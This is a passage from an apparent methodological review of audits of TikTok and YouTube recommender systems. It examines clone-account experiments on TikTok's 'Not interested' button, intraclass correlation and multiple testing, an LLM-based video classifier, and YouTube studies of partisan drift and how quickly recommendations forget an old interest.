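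Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, show how badly this error can mislead an audit. They recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts to see whether TikTok gave one side of a political dispute less reach. In the Israel and Palestine comparison, which covered 25 accounts, the p-value was 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ when they treated every hourly count as independent and 0.81 when they used one value per account. They then reassigned the political labels at random, so that no real effect of the labels remained. The test on hourly counts was still significant 95 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the test on accounts.

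Their data are an extreme case, because view counts for the same video an hour apart are nearly duplicates, while two cooking videos in one feed are at least different videos. Even so, the feedback loop between behaviour and recommendations can make the feeds of accounts that follow the same rule increasingly different. Mosnar and colleagues compared the feeds of TikTok accounts with the same setup and found that hashtag similarity between pairs ranged from 2 to 28 percent.

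### How much the clustering matters

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the fraction of the total variance that lies between groups rather than within them. Here the groups are accounts. If ρ is zero, an account's videos are no more alike than videos from different accounts in the same arm. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, give a standard correction for trials that assign whole groups, such as hospitals or classrooms, to a treatment. The variance of the estimated effect grows by a factor called the design effect,

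1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the number of observations per group. With 200 videos per account and an assumed ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99. Dividing z by the square root of 2.99 lowers it from 5.2 to 3.0.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Independent videos that 400 are worth | z for pressing against skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 2.99 | 134 | 3.0 |
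| 0.05 | 10.95 | 37 | 1.6 |

The result is significant at the 99 percent level only if ρ is below about 0.016, which is a low limit. At the average share in this test, a ρ of 0.01 means that the underlying share varies among accounts following the same rule with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and a ρ of 0.05 means about 7 points. Neither would be surprising in a feed that reacts to its own earlier recommendations.

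The cooking test gives stronger evidence that pressing the button works for an account that watches anyway than that watching and pressing works better than skipping. The gap between watching with and without a press, 30.5 against 4.75 percent, gives a z of 9.6 if the videos are independent and about 2.9 if ρ is 0.05.

Two accounts per arm are too few to estimate ρ from the data. Suppose the two skipping accounts had shares of 14 and 18 percent. That gap would be unremarkable if ρ were zero, but even if ρ were 0.05, two accounts would land within 4 points of each other about a quarter of the time. So a small gap between two accounts cannot rule out large variation among the accounts that the researchers did not run.

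A safer method is to calculate one share per account and compare the arms with a t-test, which estimates the variation from the accounts themselves. In simulated trials with no real effect and at least ten groups, Nugent and Kleinman found that this test kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5 percent. The test's degrees of freedom equal the number of groups (here, accounts) minus two. With four accounts, there are only two degrees of freedom, and the threshold for significance rises to 4.30 at the 95 percent level and 9.92 at the 99 percent level.

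Two invented sets of results with the same averages as the cooking test show how much t depends on the individual accounts. If the skipping accounts had shares of 14 and 18 percent and the pressing accounts 3.5 and 6 percent, t would be 4.8, which is significant at the 95 percent level but not at 99 percent. If the shares were 10 and 22 percent for skipping and 3 and 6.5 percent for pressing, t would be only 1.8. The z-test on the combined videos gives 5.2 in both cases because it uses only the totals.

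Longer feeds would hardly help. If ρ is 0.05, an account's 200 videos provide as much information as about 18 independent ones, and an unlimited number would provide only as much as 20. With two accounts per arm, z would stay below about 1.65 however many videos each account received. About ten accounts per arm, each with 200 videos, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size at the 99 percent level.

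A reasonable estimate of ρ would help auditors decide how many accounts to run, but earlier research may not provide one. According to *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, even medical researchers find it hard to get a robust estimate of ρ before a trial, although sample sizes depend heavily on it. Auditors could help one another estimate ρ by publishing the share for every account, along with the totals for each arm. Ibrahim and Girmay recommend reporting the design effect and the effective sample size before any test on pooled data.

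### Many runs and many tests

The main TikTok experiment had more accounts because it repeated the comparison in five runs for each topic. Kaplan and colleagues tested each run separately, again adding up the two accounts in each arm, and counted the runs that showed a significant difference, so the clustering problem affects every test. If the two rules were equally effective, a test at the 99 percent level should produce a false positive 1 percent of the time. The rate would be about 14 percent with a ρ of 0.01 and about 44 percent with a ρ of 0.05.

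The researchers could get more from the same data by calculating the gap between the arms in each run and testing whether the average of the five gaps differs from zero. This treats each run as one observation. It accounts for differences between accounts without assuming a value for ρ, and removes changes that affect a whole run, such as a shift in the supply of videos. With five runs, t must exceed 2.78 at the 95 percent level or 4.60 at the 99 percent level. The signs of the gaps are also informative, because if the rules were equally effective, all five gaps would have the same sign in only one of 16 experiments on average.

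Combining runs is even more important for detecting relapse, which occurs when an account that resumed watching a topic has a significantly higher on-topic share than one that kept rejecting it. Each comparison within a run has only one account per condition, so researchers cannot measure how much two accounts following the same rule would differ. One run therefore cannot separate the effect of resuming from ordinary drift.

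Running many tests also raises the chance of a false positive. The fifteen runs include fifteen comparisons of pressing with skipping and thirty tests for relapse. If these 45 tests were independent, each had an actual false-positive rate of 1 percent, and no real effects existed, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 36 percent. This matters most for a claim that rests on one or two significant runs.

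A common remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among results reported as significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that depends on its rank. With 18 tests at the 5 percent level, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.003, the second smallest below twice that, and so on. If a p-value further down the list meets its threshold, all the smaller ones count as significant too. Morosini and colleagues applied this procedure to 18 tests whose two smallest p-values were 0.024 and 0.031, and neither remained significant.

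Correcting for multiple tests cannot repair p-values that were already wrong. The result that Ibrahim and Girmay obtained by pooling hourly counts would have survived any such correction. They also analysed their data in 24 defensible ways and found a significant difference in 19, with effects in both directions. In a cloning audit, researchers might choose whether to analyse all 200 videos or only the last 100, and how strictly to define a cooking video. They can guard against choosing the most favourable combination by fixing the analysis before they collect the data.

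### When accounts affect one another

The definition of Δ assumes that an account's feed depends on its own behaviour and not on what the other clones do. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. For example, a platform might infer from a shared device, advertising identifier or internet address that several clones belong to one person. Presses by one clone could then reduce the topic in another clone's feed. If the pressing arm affects the skipping arm in this way, their feeds become more alike and the comparison understates the difference between the rules.

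Liu and colleagues gave every account its own internet address and kept all the addresses in one region, so that neither a shared connection nor a different location would affect the comparison. Kaplan and colleagues ran each account on a separate emulated phone and used a separate proxy for each so they could record its traffic separately, but separate proxies do not necessarily give accounts different public addresses. Researchers can check for leakage by running some baseline accounts on the clones' network and others on a different one. If only those on the clones' network start to receive more of the topic, the platform is probably linking the accounts.

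Separate connections can also bias the comparison. Mosnar and colleagues found that a user's location strongly affects the TikTok feed, and that some of the proxy servers they rented were not in the country the provider had stated. If one arm always used such a server, its feed might differ because of the server's location rather than the arm's behaviour. Assigning connections to arms at random in each run would keep this from affecting the same arm every time.

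Platforms also look for automated accounts, and some behaviours may attract more suspicion than others. In the same study, TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and fifteen more after it ended. Most of the fifteen had only watched videos, without liking or following. If TikTok similarly restricted accounts that skip everything, comparing them with accounts that press a button would partly measure how TikTok treats suspected bots. Researchers should therefore report how many accounts they lost in each arm. Liu and colleagues lost one of 140, and Morosini and colleagues found no evidence that losses differed between their conditions.

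Accounts can also influence each other through the recommender's training data, even if the platform never links them. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, 2023) studies this problem in experiments that platforms run to compare two algorithms. Each algorithm learns partly from data that the other generated, so neither performs as it would alone. The paper calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias" and reports finding it in a large test on a real recommender.

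The effect should be negligible in a cloning audit, since a handful of accounts adds almost nothing to the data from TikTok's more than one billion monthly users. For the same reason, the audit shows only what happens when one user changes behaviour and everyone else carries on as before. Platforms usually want to measure what *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the global treatment effect, which compares everyone receiving one version with everyone receiving the other. If millions of people began rejecting betting clips, the recommender might learn to show fewer of them to others as well, and creators might make fewer. A comparison between a few clones cannot detect either change.

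### Arms that run at different times

Running the arms side by side controls for changes on the platform only in comparisons within a run. Comparing the skipping accounts from the first cooking run, on 27 March 2025, with the pressing accounts from the last, on 17 April, would mix the difference between the two rules with three weeks of platform changes. Comparing the clones with their original has the same problem.

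Even when all the accounts start together, those that skip videos reach their 200th sooner than those that watch. A gap of minutes or an hour is unlikely to matter much, unless a major event changes what people are posting. If researchers spread a run over several days, they would have to schedule breaks at the same times for every arm.

### Generalising from one history

The five cooking runs all used clones of the same original account. They can show that a result can be repeated with new accounts, but not that it would hold for someone who had watched different cooking videos. The original account's history might have been mostly baking videos, for example, and baking might be easier for the recommender to recognise and remove than cooking in general.

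Biologists have disagreed about a similar case. Lazic and colleagues described an experiment in which each mouse received two treatments twice, and counted the four measurements from one mouse as independent. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* argues that because these measurements share the mouse's genetics, age and environment, treating them as independent can produce too many false positives when researchers want to learn about more than that one mouse. Similarly, five runs from one history give five observations of how the recommender treats that history, but only one of how it treats people who like cooking.

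This distinction can be added to the definition of Δ. The average effect across a population of users is the average of Δₕ over their different histories. Suppose researchers use H histories and repeat the experiment m times with each. The variance of their estimate of the average effect is

σₕ² / H + σₑ² / (H × m),

where σₕ is the standard deviation of the true effect between histories and σₑ is the standard deviation of the chance error in a single run. More runs reduce only the second term. If both standard deviations were 5 percentage points, five runs from one history would give a standard error of about 5.5 points. One run from each of five histories would give about 3.2 points for the same number of clones.

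The value of σₕ for feed controls on TikTok is unknown, but there is some reason to think it is not zero. Morosini and colleagues found on X that the same profile change could increase the amount of a type of content for one simulated user and decrease it for another, so the average effect across users was close to zero.

With one original account per topic, researchers also cannot separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the account's history. If a control worked better for betting than for cooking, the cause might be betting videos in general or the particular 200 videos in the betting account's history. Using several originals per topic would show how much results vary within a topic, so researchers could judge whether a difference between topics is larger than that variation.

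Liu and colleagues gave every arm the same five lists of videos, so their results don't rely on one history. This gives a better estimate of the average effect, but with only one account per list and arm, it cannot show whether a control works better for some histories than for others. To test that, researchers need several histories and several clones of each in every arm. Replay makes this practical because each additional history requires only one new recording.

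## What did cloning show about TikTok's "Not interested" button?

Kaplan and colleagues ran their main experiment fifteen times between 27 March and 22 April 2025, five times each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Watching a video on the topic and then pressing "Not interested" usually reduced the topic's presence in the feed more than skipping did. When accounts went back to watching the topic, it often returned, though less often after presses than after skips.

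The researchers wanted topics that differed in how common and how harmful they were. Cooking videos are common and mostly harmless. They expected fitness videos to be common too, but some promote unrealistic body standards. Betting videos are rarer and can contribute to addiction.

The experiment had three phases of 200 videos each. In phase 1, which took place once per topic on 17 March, an original account built up an interest in the topic. Each run then began with four clones of that account. In phase 2, two clones watched each video on the topic and pressed "Not interested", while the other two skipped every video. In phase 3, one clone from each pair went back to watching the topic and the other carried on as before. Each run also had two baseline accounts that skipped everything. One was new, and the other was a clone of an account that had already skipped 200 videos, so it had seen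 as many videos as the topic clones.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: on-topic share of the original account | 44.5 percent | 38 percent | 44.5 percent |
| Phase 1: on-topic share of the baseline | 8.5 percent | 1.5 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Phase 2: runs in which pressing beat skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Phase 3: relapses after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
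| Phase 3: relapses after pressing | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

TikTok adapted to all three interests within 200 videos. Betting became about 30 times as common as in the baseline feed, and cooking about five times as common. Fitness and betting each accounted for three in every 200 videos in the baseline feed. Each phase 1 figure comes from a single account that had also searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results, so they don't show how quickly TikTok would have adapted based on activity in the feed alone.

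### Rejecting the topic

In the small cooking test, accounts that pressed the button had a 4.75 percent share, which was not significantly different from that of the baseline accounts. In the main runs, both methods reduced the topic during phase 2. Pressing did significantly better in ten of the fifteen runs, and skipping did so in none. The clustering of videos within accounts weakens each of these tests but not the overall pattern. If the two methods were equally effective and the intraclass correlation were 0.05, enough to make the result of the cooking test insignificant, pressing would appear significantly better by chance in about 22 percent of runs. It would do so in ten or more of fifteen runs in only about one experiment in 4,000.

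Kaplan and colleagues describe skipping as just as effective as pressing the button in the other five runs, but their test could have missed a useful difference. If skipping left a topic at 12 percent of the feed and pressing the button left it at 7 percent, the gap would not be significant at their 99 percent level, even though the accounts using the button would see about two-fifths fewer videos on the topic.

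The effect of skipping may be compatible with earlier evidence that seems to conflict with it. In an interview published by the University of Washington (2024), a member of the team that had analysed donated viewing records said that scrolling past a video faster did not seem to affect the algorithm as much as following its creator. The skipping clones scrolled faster than other accounts, but they also stopped watching cooking videos to the end. The fall from 30.5 to 16 percent in the cooking test could therefore come mostly from the missing full views rather than the skips.

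### Going back to the topic

Across the three topics, Kaplan and colleagues counted 11 relapses in 15 comparisons after skipping and 5 in 15 after pressing.

An account counts as relapsed if its feed has significantly more videos on the old topic than the feed of the account that kept rejecting it. A relapse can therefore involve much less of the topic than the word suggests, though the paper's abstract says that many accounts "find their feeds dominated by such content again". If the account that kept rejecting the topic saw none of it in 200 videos, seven videos in the other account's feed would be enough. If it saw ten, the other account would need 25, or 12.5 percent of its feed. The researchers plot the number of on-topic videos for every account, but the tally of relapses doesn't show how much of the topic came back. The average share of on-topic videos among the accounts that resumed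 watching would be more informative.

Ordinary differences between accounts could produce some of the relapses. If resuming had no real effect and the intraclass correlation were 0.05, 11 or more relapses in 15 comparisons would almost never occur, but five or more would occur in about 21 percent of experiments. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 21 percent would fall to about 0.2 percent. The evidence that topics return after skipping is therefore strong. The strength of the evidence that they return after pressing depends on how much accounts with the same instructions vary, which nobody has measured for these feeds.

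Kaplan and colleagues conclude that pressing "Not interested" protects an account better than skipping if its behaviour later changes. The counts, 11 of 15 against 5 of 15, fit that conclusion, but a Fisher exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. The data also allow a more direct comparison between the two accounts in each run that had gone back to watching, one after pressing and the other after skipping. Averaging the difference between them over the runs would show whether the earlier presses still had an effect.

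Accounts that had pressed "Not interested" relapsed less often than accounts that had skipped, and the tally may understate the button's advantage. Accounts that keep pressing usually see less of the topic than accounts that keep skipping, so after they stop, it takes fewer on-topic videos for them to count as relapsed.

Betting relapsed least, which would be good news for people trying to stop gambling. This may be because an account can only resume watching a topic if some of it still appears. At the baseline level, an account would see about 17 cooking videos in 200 but only three betting videos. However, fitness was just as rare in the baseline feed as betting, and it relapsed in four of five runs after skipping. The differences between topics are also uncertain, since five relapses out of five and two out of five could come from the same underlying rate.

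### Does the button wear off?

The experiment doesn't show that the button's effect wears off by itself, because the accounts that stopped pressing it also began to watch every video on the topic that appeared. Those views could have brought the topic back even if the recommender still counted every earlier press. The university's article about the study, *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* by Northeastern Global News, suggests that the effect does wear off by itself when it reports that rejected topics may reappear "within minutes after stopping". The paper measures the return of a topic in videos, not minutes.

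Kaplan and colleagues tested only accounts that resumed watching the topic they had rejected, so their results don't show whether the effect of pressing "Not interested" fades on its own. Suppose Ines presses the button on betting clips for a week and then stops. If the effect fades, betting clips will come back even if she never watches another one. Otherwise, they should stay rare until she starts watching them again.

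To separate the two, researchers would need clones that press the button throughout phase 2 and then give no further signals about the topic. They could leave some of these clones idle and fetch their recommendations without scrolling, as in the validation test. They would use different clones for the fetches immediately after the last press, a day later and a week later, in case fetching itself has an effect. Idle clones that had never pressed the button would show how much the feed changes anyway. If betting content increased only among the clones that had pressed it, the effect of the presses would be wearing off.

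Phases 2 and 3 took place on the same day in every run, so the study tested the button's effect only within hours of the last press. An effect that lasts for a day might be gone after a month.

A second additional arm would show whether the old interest still affects the feed after clones press the button. Accounts that had never shown interest in betting would start watching betting videos in phase 3, at the same time as those clones. If the clones' feeds filled with betting faster, TikTok would probably have kept some of what it had learned in phase 1. If both groups' feeds filled at the same rate, the relapse would look like an ordinary new interest.

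| Before phase 3 | During phase 3 | Included in the study? | What the arm adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest, then presses | Keeps pressing | Yes | The level under continued rejection |
| Interest, then presses | Watches the topic | Yes | The effect of resuming |
| Interest, then presses | Idle, with the feed fetched at intervals | No | Whether the presses wear off |
| No interest | Watches the topic | No | How fast a new interest builds up |

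The two accounts in each pair also didn't start phase 3 in exactly the same state. Northeastern Global News reports that the researchers made new clones of the phase 2 accounts, but according to the paper, the same accounts continued. By then, the accounts in each pair had followed the same instructions on separate feeds of 200 videos. One might have been shown 15 betting videos and rejected them all, while the other was shown only five. If the first then resumed watching, its share of betting videos might be higher partly because its feed had contained more of them all along.

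This adds chance variation to each comparison, but it shouldn't favour relapses on average unless the researchers chose which account would switch by looking at its feed. They could reduce the variation by comparing how much each account's share changed between phases 2 and 3. Making new clones at the end of phase 2 would be better, but the replay method would have to copy button presses as well as views and skips, and the researchers had only shown that it could copy viewing in the feed.

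Even if renewed watching explains every relapse, people can disagree about whether TikTok should respond to it. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, asks what should happen when a user's instruction conflicts with later behaviour. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, points out that people may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they want to check whether it is true. A recommender can't reliably infer the reason from watch time. Someone who rejected cooking videos in March and watches them in April has probably changed their mind. But if Ines watches a betting clip to the end after a week of rejecting such clips, she may have slipped, and she might want her earlier "Not interested" presses to outweigh that one view.

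### How the classifier affects the results

Kaplan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to decide which videos were on topic, because many videos have no hashtags and creators sometimes use code words to avoid suppression. The model received each video's description and hashtags, related search terms TikTok suggested, and the creator's name and profile text, but not the video itself.

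The categories were fairly broad. The prompt for fitness also listed "health" and "exercise", and the one for sports betting included fantasy sports.

To check the model, four of the researchers labelled 300 videos per topic, half from searches for the topic and half from the For You page. Their labels agreed almost perfectly. Precision is the proportion of videos the model marked as on-topic that were on-topic, and recall is the proportion of on-topic videos that it found.

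| Topic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.966 | 0.791 |
| Fitness | 0.992 | 0.885 |
| Sports betting | 0.992 | 0.915 |

The model missed about one cooking video in five, so the researchers regard their cooking figures as a lower bound. The published scores allow a rough correction. If r is recall and f is the proportion of off-topic videos that the model wrongly marks as on-topic, then

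true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f).

For cooking, the scores imply an f of about 0.009. Correcting for misses with this value raises the original account's share from 44.5 to about 56 percent. In the small cooking test, the share rises from 30.5 to about 38 percent for watching, from 16 to about 19 percent for skipping, and from 4.75 to about 5 percent for pressing. The gap between skipping and pressing grows from about 11 to 14 points, so the misses made the difference look smaller than it was.

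These corrected figures are approximate. The cooking scores also imply that the researchers counted only about 72 of the 300 videos as cooking, although 150 came from cooking searches. With so few cooking videos, the true recall could plausibly be between 68 and 87 percent.

False positives matter more for rare topics. The scores for fitness and betting imply that the model wrongly marked about 0.7 percent of off-topic videos, or between one and two in a feed of 200. The model marked only three videos in the baselines for each of these topics, so perhaps half of those were mistakes.

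The correction assumes that the model misses the same proportion of cooking videos in every arm, which may not be true. The model's classifications also determined which videos the accounts watched and rejected. When the model failed to recognise a cooking video, a pressing clone skipped it without pressing the button. TikTok could therefore have learned to withhold cooking videos with obvious hashtags while still showing those with vague descriptions, many of which the model would have missed when counting. The model's counts would then be a lower bound on the amount of cooking in a feed, but they could still overstate the button's effect.

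The validation could not detect this problem because the researchers who labelled the videos saw only the text that the model received. They would also have missed a cooking video whose text didn't mention food. Videos found through a keyword search are also likely to have clearer descriptions than those in an ordinary feed. A better check would be to have people watch and label a random sample of videos from each arm, without knowing which arm each video came from, and then to compare the model's recall between arms.

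### From test accounts to users

Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would see changes of the same size. Their accounts only watched videos, skipped them and pressed "Not interested", without liking, sharing, commenting or following anyone. They also pressed it on every video on the topic that the classifier recognised, while most people would miss some or lose patience.

The accounts showed no new interest to replace the old one, either. A person who rejects betting clips might start watching gardening videos, giving TikTok something else to recommend. A skipping clone gave TikTok 200 skips and no sign of another interest. The button might therefore work better for people who find something else they like, although it might work less well for people who sometimes linger on unwanted videos.

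The researchers also stress that their results don't contradict users who say the button fails. A feed that goes from 30 percent cooking to 16 percent has changed a lot, but someone who expected no more cooking would still see it in about one of every six videos. That person might be annoyed even at 5 percent, though an account that never showed interest in cooking can get that much.

TikTok had not replied to Northeastern Global News's request for comment when the outlet published its article. In the article, Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the study's authors, argues that a button that does not work as labeled is a "dark pattern", a design that misleads users, and violates the European Union's Digital Services Act. The experiment alone cannot establish that TikTok's button is mislabeled. The researchers measured topics, but TikTok's narrower description of the button covers only videos from the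 same creator or with the same audio. By that description, the fall in cooking videos is more than TikTok said the button would do. A direct test would count how often a rejected creator or sound appeared again.

The case is stronger against the broader promise to limit "this type of content", but TikTok doesn't say by how much or for how long. A regulator would have to decide whether users can reasonably expect pressing the button to outweigh what they watch afterward.

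### What has changed since April 2025

TikTok still offered the button when it announced new controls in June 2025. Those controls included Manage Topics, a group of settings for broad topics that TikTok had been piloting in the United States since 2024, according to the music distribution company RouteNote. The categories include "Food & Drinks" and "Health & Fitness", which roughly match two of the topics in the study. Sports is also a category, but turning it down would affect far more than betting videos.

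TikTok also introduced Smart Keyword Filters, which use AI to filter out videos containing a word or its synonyms. This may work better for Ines than the button, because a filter on "betting" keeps applying to what she sees, while a press is only one signal among many. The filter might still miss clips whose text doesn't mention betting. Kaplan and colleagues tested neither control, but their design could test both. Starting from the same history, one clone could set a filter, another could turn the topic down and a third could press the button.

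The same announcement says TikTok interrupts frequent recommendations of some videos that may be harmful in large amounts, such as extreme fitness content. If that safeguard was already active in April 2025, it could have held down the share of fitness videos in every arm, whatever the accounts did.

Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* also announced a more fundamental change, the retraining of the American recommender. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) wrote that the joint venture "has revised" the algorithm, in an opinion on whether federal employees could use the app. The revision was meant to protect government information. Neither document explains how the system now treats a press of "Not interested".

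The figures from spring 2025 therefore describe an earlier system, at least for American users. The new one might respond to the button similarly, since retraining can change a model's estimates without changing which signals it uses. Finding out would require a new experiment.

Some teenagers will no longer have a personalised feed for the "Not interested" button to change. Mallon (2026) reports in *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal* that TikTok agreed to end the customised For You page for teenage users in Alabama. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* that TikTok's latest announcements also include new protections for teenagers.

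Anyone repeating the study faces another difficulty, because TikTok may give accounts different versions of the app at the same time. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sealed document, reported by Bloomberg, showing that the company withheld a safety change from 10 percent of its US users to measure the effect on engagement. If TikTok tested a change to its recommender the same way, withholding it from a random 10 percent of accounts, two clones would get different versions 18 percent of the time. With four clones, the chance that at least one would not get the change is 34 percent.

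A control might also work for some accounts and not for others. A New York lawsuit alleges that TikTok gave some young users safety features that did nothing, as part of experiments in 2023, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026). TikTok disputes the allegations. If the company ever tested "Not interested" this way, a clone with a dummy button would look like evidence that the button fails. Auditors could detect this only by running enough clones per arm to see one behave differently from the rest.

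## What have shared-history experiments found on YouTube?

Two teams used re-enactment on YouTube before the TikTok study. In August 2022, Liu and colleagues tested which feed controls remove an unwanted topic. In early 2023, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether YouTube's recommender leads people to extreme political videos or people choose them anyway. They also measured how many videos of another kind an account must watch before its recommendations lose an old political leaning.

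### Copying a user, then letting the recommender choose

Earlier research on YouTube and radicalisation gave conflicting answers. Audits with sock puppets tended to find biased recommendations. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), for example, trained accounts on videos of one political ideology, then recorded their homepages and a trail of recommendations starting from a chosen video. Studies of real people's browsing found that people did not watch more radical videos over time, and that those who watched them also tended to visit similar material elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that neither approach isolates the recommender's effect, because the audits show what someone would see by following recommendations blindly, the browsing data show what people actually watch, and neither compares the two for the same person.

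In the counterfactual bots method, four accounts first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. The control account then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose theirs by rule. One always took the top video in the sidebar, the list of recommendations beside the current video. Another picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and the last picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.

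The histories came from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers selected 125 users: 32 who watched almost only centrist channels and 93 who watched varying amounts of far-right content. Far-right histories made up 1.12 percent of the total, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two. The researchers classified each person by the first 60 videos alone, so the later viewing they wanted to compare did not influence the selection. They aimed to run the experiment three times per person and completed 2.61 runs on average, which gave the total of 1,304 sequences.

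The researchers gave each video its channel's partisan score. Scores average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and positive scores are right-leaning. They called channels within one standard deviation of zero centrist, and those more than two standard deviations to the right far-right. They subtracted the score of what each rule-following account watched from the score of what the control watched.

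| How the account chose its videos | Estimated gap to the real user's viewing | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Top sidebar video | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 0.59 |

All three gaps are positive, so the users watched videos further to the right than those the recommender supplied to accounts with the same history. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi describes the gap as "an intrinsic preference of users for such content" compared with what the algorithm recommends. Even the largest gap is smaller than the distance between an average channel and the edge of the centrist range.

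These figures are intercepts from a regression that also includes the position in the sequence and the number of centrist, right-leaning and far-right videos in the shared history. They equal the average gap only if the researchers centred those variables first. Each far-right video in the shared history widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so ten more would widen it by roughly as much as the intercept for the top sidebar video. The position in the sequence had no measurable effect, so there was no sign of a gradual shift towards more extreme videos over 60 steps.

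The researchers also looked at people who had just watched several far-right videos in a row, since earlier work had found that such bursts predict more far-right viewing later. After these bursts, the gap between the people and the rule-following accounts grew. The people went on to watch more partisan videos than the accounts that had watched the same burst and then followed recommendations. If the recommender were overreacting to the burst, those accounts should have drifted to the right as well.

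### What the preference gap leaves open

The control account's list reflects YouTube's recommendations as well as the person's preferences, because the person who produced it saw recommendations while using YouTube and may have picked many of the videos from them. Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, put the share of YouTube viewing that originates from recommendations at 76 percent. The experiment therefore compares a person who chooses among recommendations, searches and links with an account that leaves the choice to the recommender. It doesn't show what the person would have watched without any recommendations.

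The "moderate" category is also broad. Scores belong to channels, and most non-political channels presumably score near zero, so an account that drifted from far-right commentary to football highlights would count as having moved to moderate content. This would change what someone sees, but not in the same way as being offered mainstream news.

Habib and Nithyanand object to audits in which accounts follow a fixed path, whatever history the accounts start with. They argue that a recommender responds to what people select, so an audit without meaningful selection studies the recommendations and not the system. In their own audit, accounts selected videos that expressed an assigned emotion. These accounts received more videos expressing anger or grievance than control accounts did, and the effect grew over time.

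The two findings can both be right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues removed the user's choices to see what the recommender does without them, and found that it supplied less partisan videos. Their rule-following accounts could not reproduce the situation of someone who keeps picking the angriest video on offer.

Halving the watch times, which made the experiment feasible, is probably a smaller problem. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) had accounts watch 100, 50, 25 or 10 percent of each training video. They found no significant difference in the popularity, channel variety or subject matter of the later recommendations, but each comparison used only four sets of recommendations per setting. Between full and half viewing, the interval for the change in subject matter runs from −0.05 to 0 on their similarity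 scale. Replacing all the training videos changed the same measure by 0.03 in one test and 0.06 in another, so the data don't rule out a nearly equal effect from halving the watch times.

The panel recorded no viewing on phones. The channel scores are approximate. Their rank correlation with existing lists of left- and right-wing channels was 0.65, and about 20 percent of the videos had no score. The researchers left those videos out of the main analysis, then repeated it with estimated scores as a check. In 2019, YouTube changed its algorithm and said that viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" had fallen by 50 to 70 percent. The researchers restrict their conclusions to the period after 2019, and the experiment can't be rerun on the older system.

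### How long an old interest lasts

In another experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured the recommender's "forgetting time", the number of videos an account must watch after changing its habits before its recommendations look like those of a moderate user with no far-right history. Each account copied one of 44 far-right viewers for 30 or 120 videos, then switched to the history of a randomly chosen centrist viewer for another 120. The researchers recorded the sidebar and homepage at every step, across 233 sequences.

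While the account with the long history was still watching far-right videos, it served as the control for the account that had switched after 30 videos. Once both had switched, the researchers could compare them to see whether the effects of a longer history last longer.

Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar's average score matched that of a centrist user, while the control's sidebar stayed almost as partisan as before. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar between 30 and 40 videos after the switch. Quadrupling the length of the far-right history did not slow this down.

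The homepage started with less partisan content, and its average score also became roughly neutral after about 30 videos. But a small fraction of the homepage was still far-right 90 videos after the switch. When the far-right history was longer, the homepage changed more slowly, and its average score was still higher at that point.

The average can be neutral even when far-right and far-left videos remain, because they cancel each other out. For someone like Ines, who wants a kind of video gone, the fraction that remains matters more than the average. That fraction was still changing when the first comparison ended.

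Some of the change in sidebar recommendations after the switch may reflect the video that was playing rather than a change in what YouTube inferred about the user. Sidebar recommendations depend partly on the current video, and after the switch the accounts were playing centrist videos. Chandio and colleagues found strong evidence that the current video affects recommendations. They trained accounts on 32 videos, opened one more video and followed the recommendations from there. Changing that one video generally affected the recommendations more than changing all 32 training videos.

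The current video doesn't explain everything, though, because the sidebar became neutral only after about 30 centrist videos. To separate the effect of the current video from that of watch history, researchers could make both accounts open the same neutral video at regular intervals and compare only the sidebars beside it.

Many of these users would have needed weeks to watch thirty videos at their original pace. If the accounts with short and long histories started together, they switched at different times, so changes on YouTube in between could have contributed to the difference between their homepages.

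### Seven ways to treat an unwanted topic

The accounts in the forgetting experiment lost an interest by watching something else, an approach that Liu and colleagues compared with YouTube's feed controls. Each of their 140 accounts watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (atheists who actively criticise religion), the American political left or the American political right. On average across the four topics, the on-topic share of the homepage rose from 7 to 28.5 percent.

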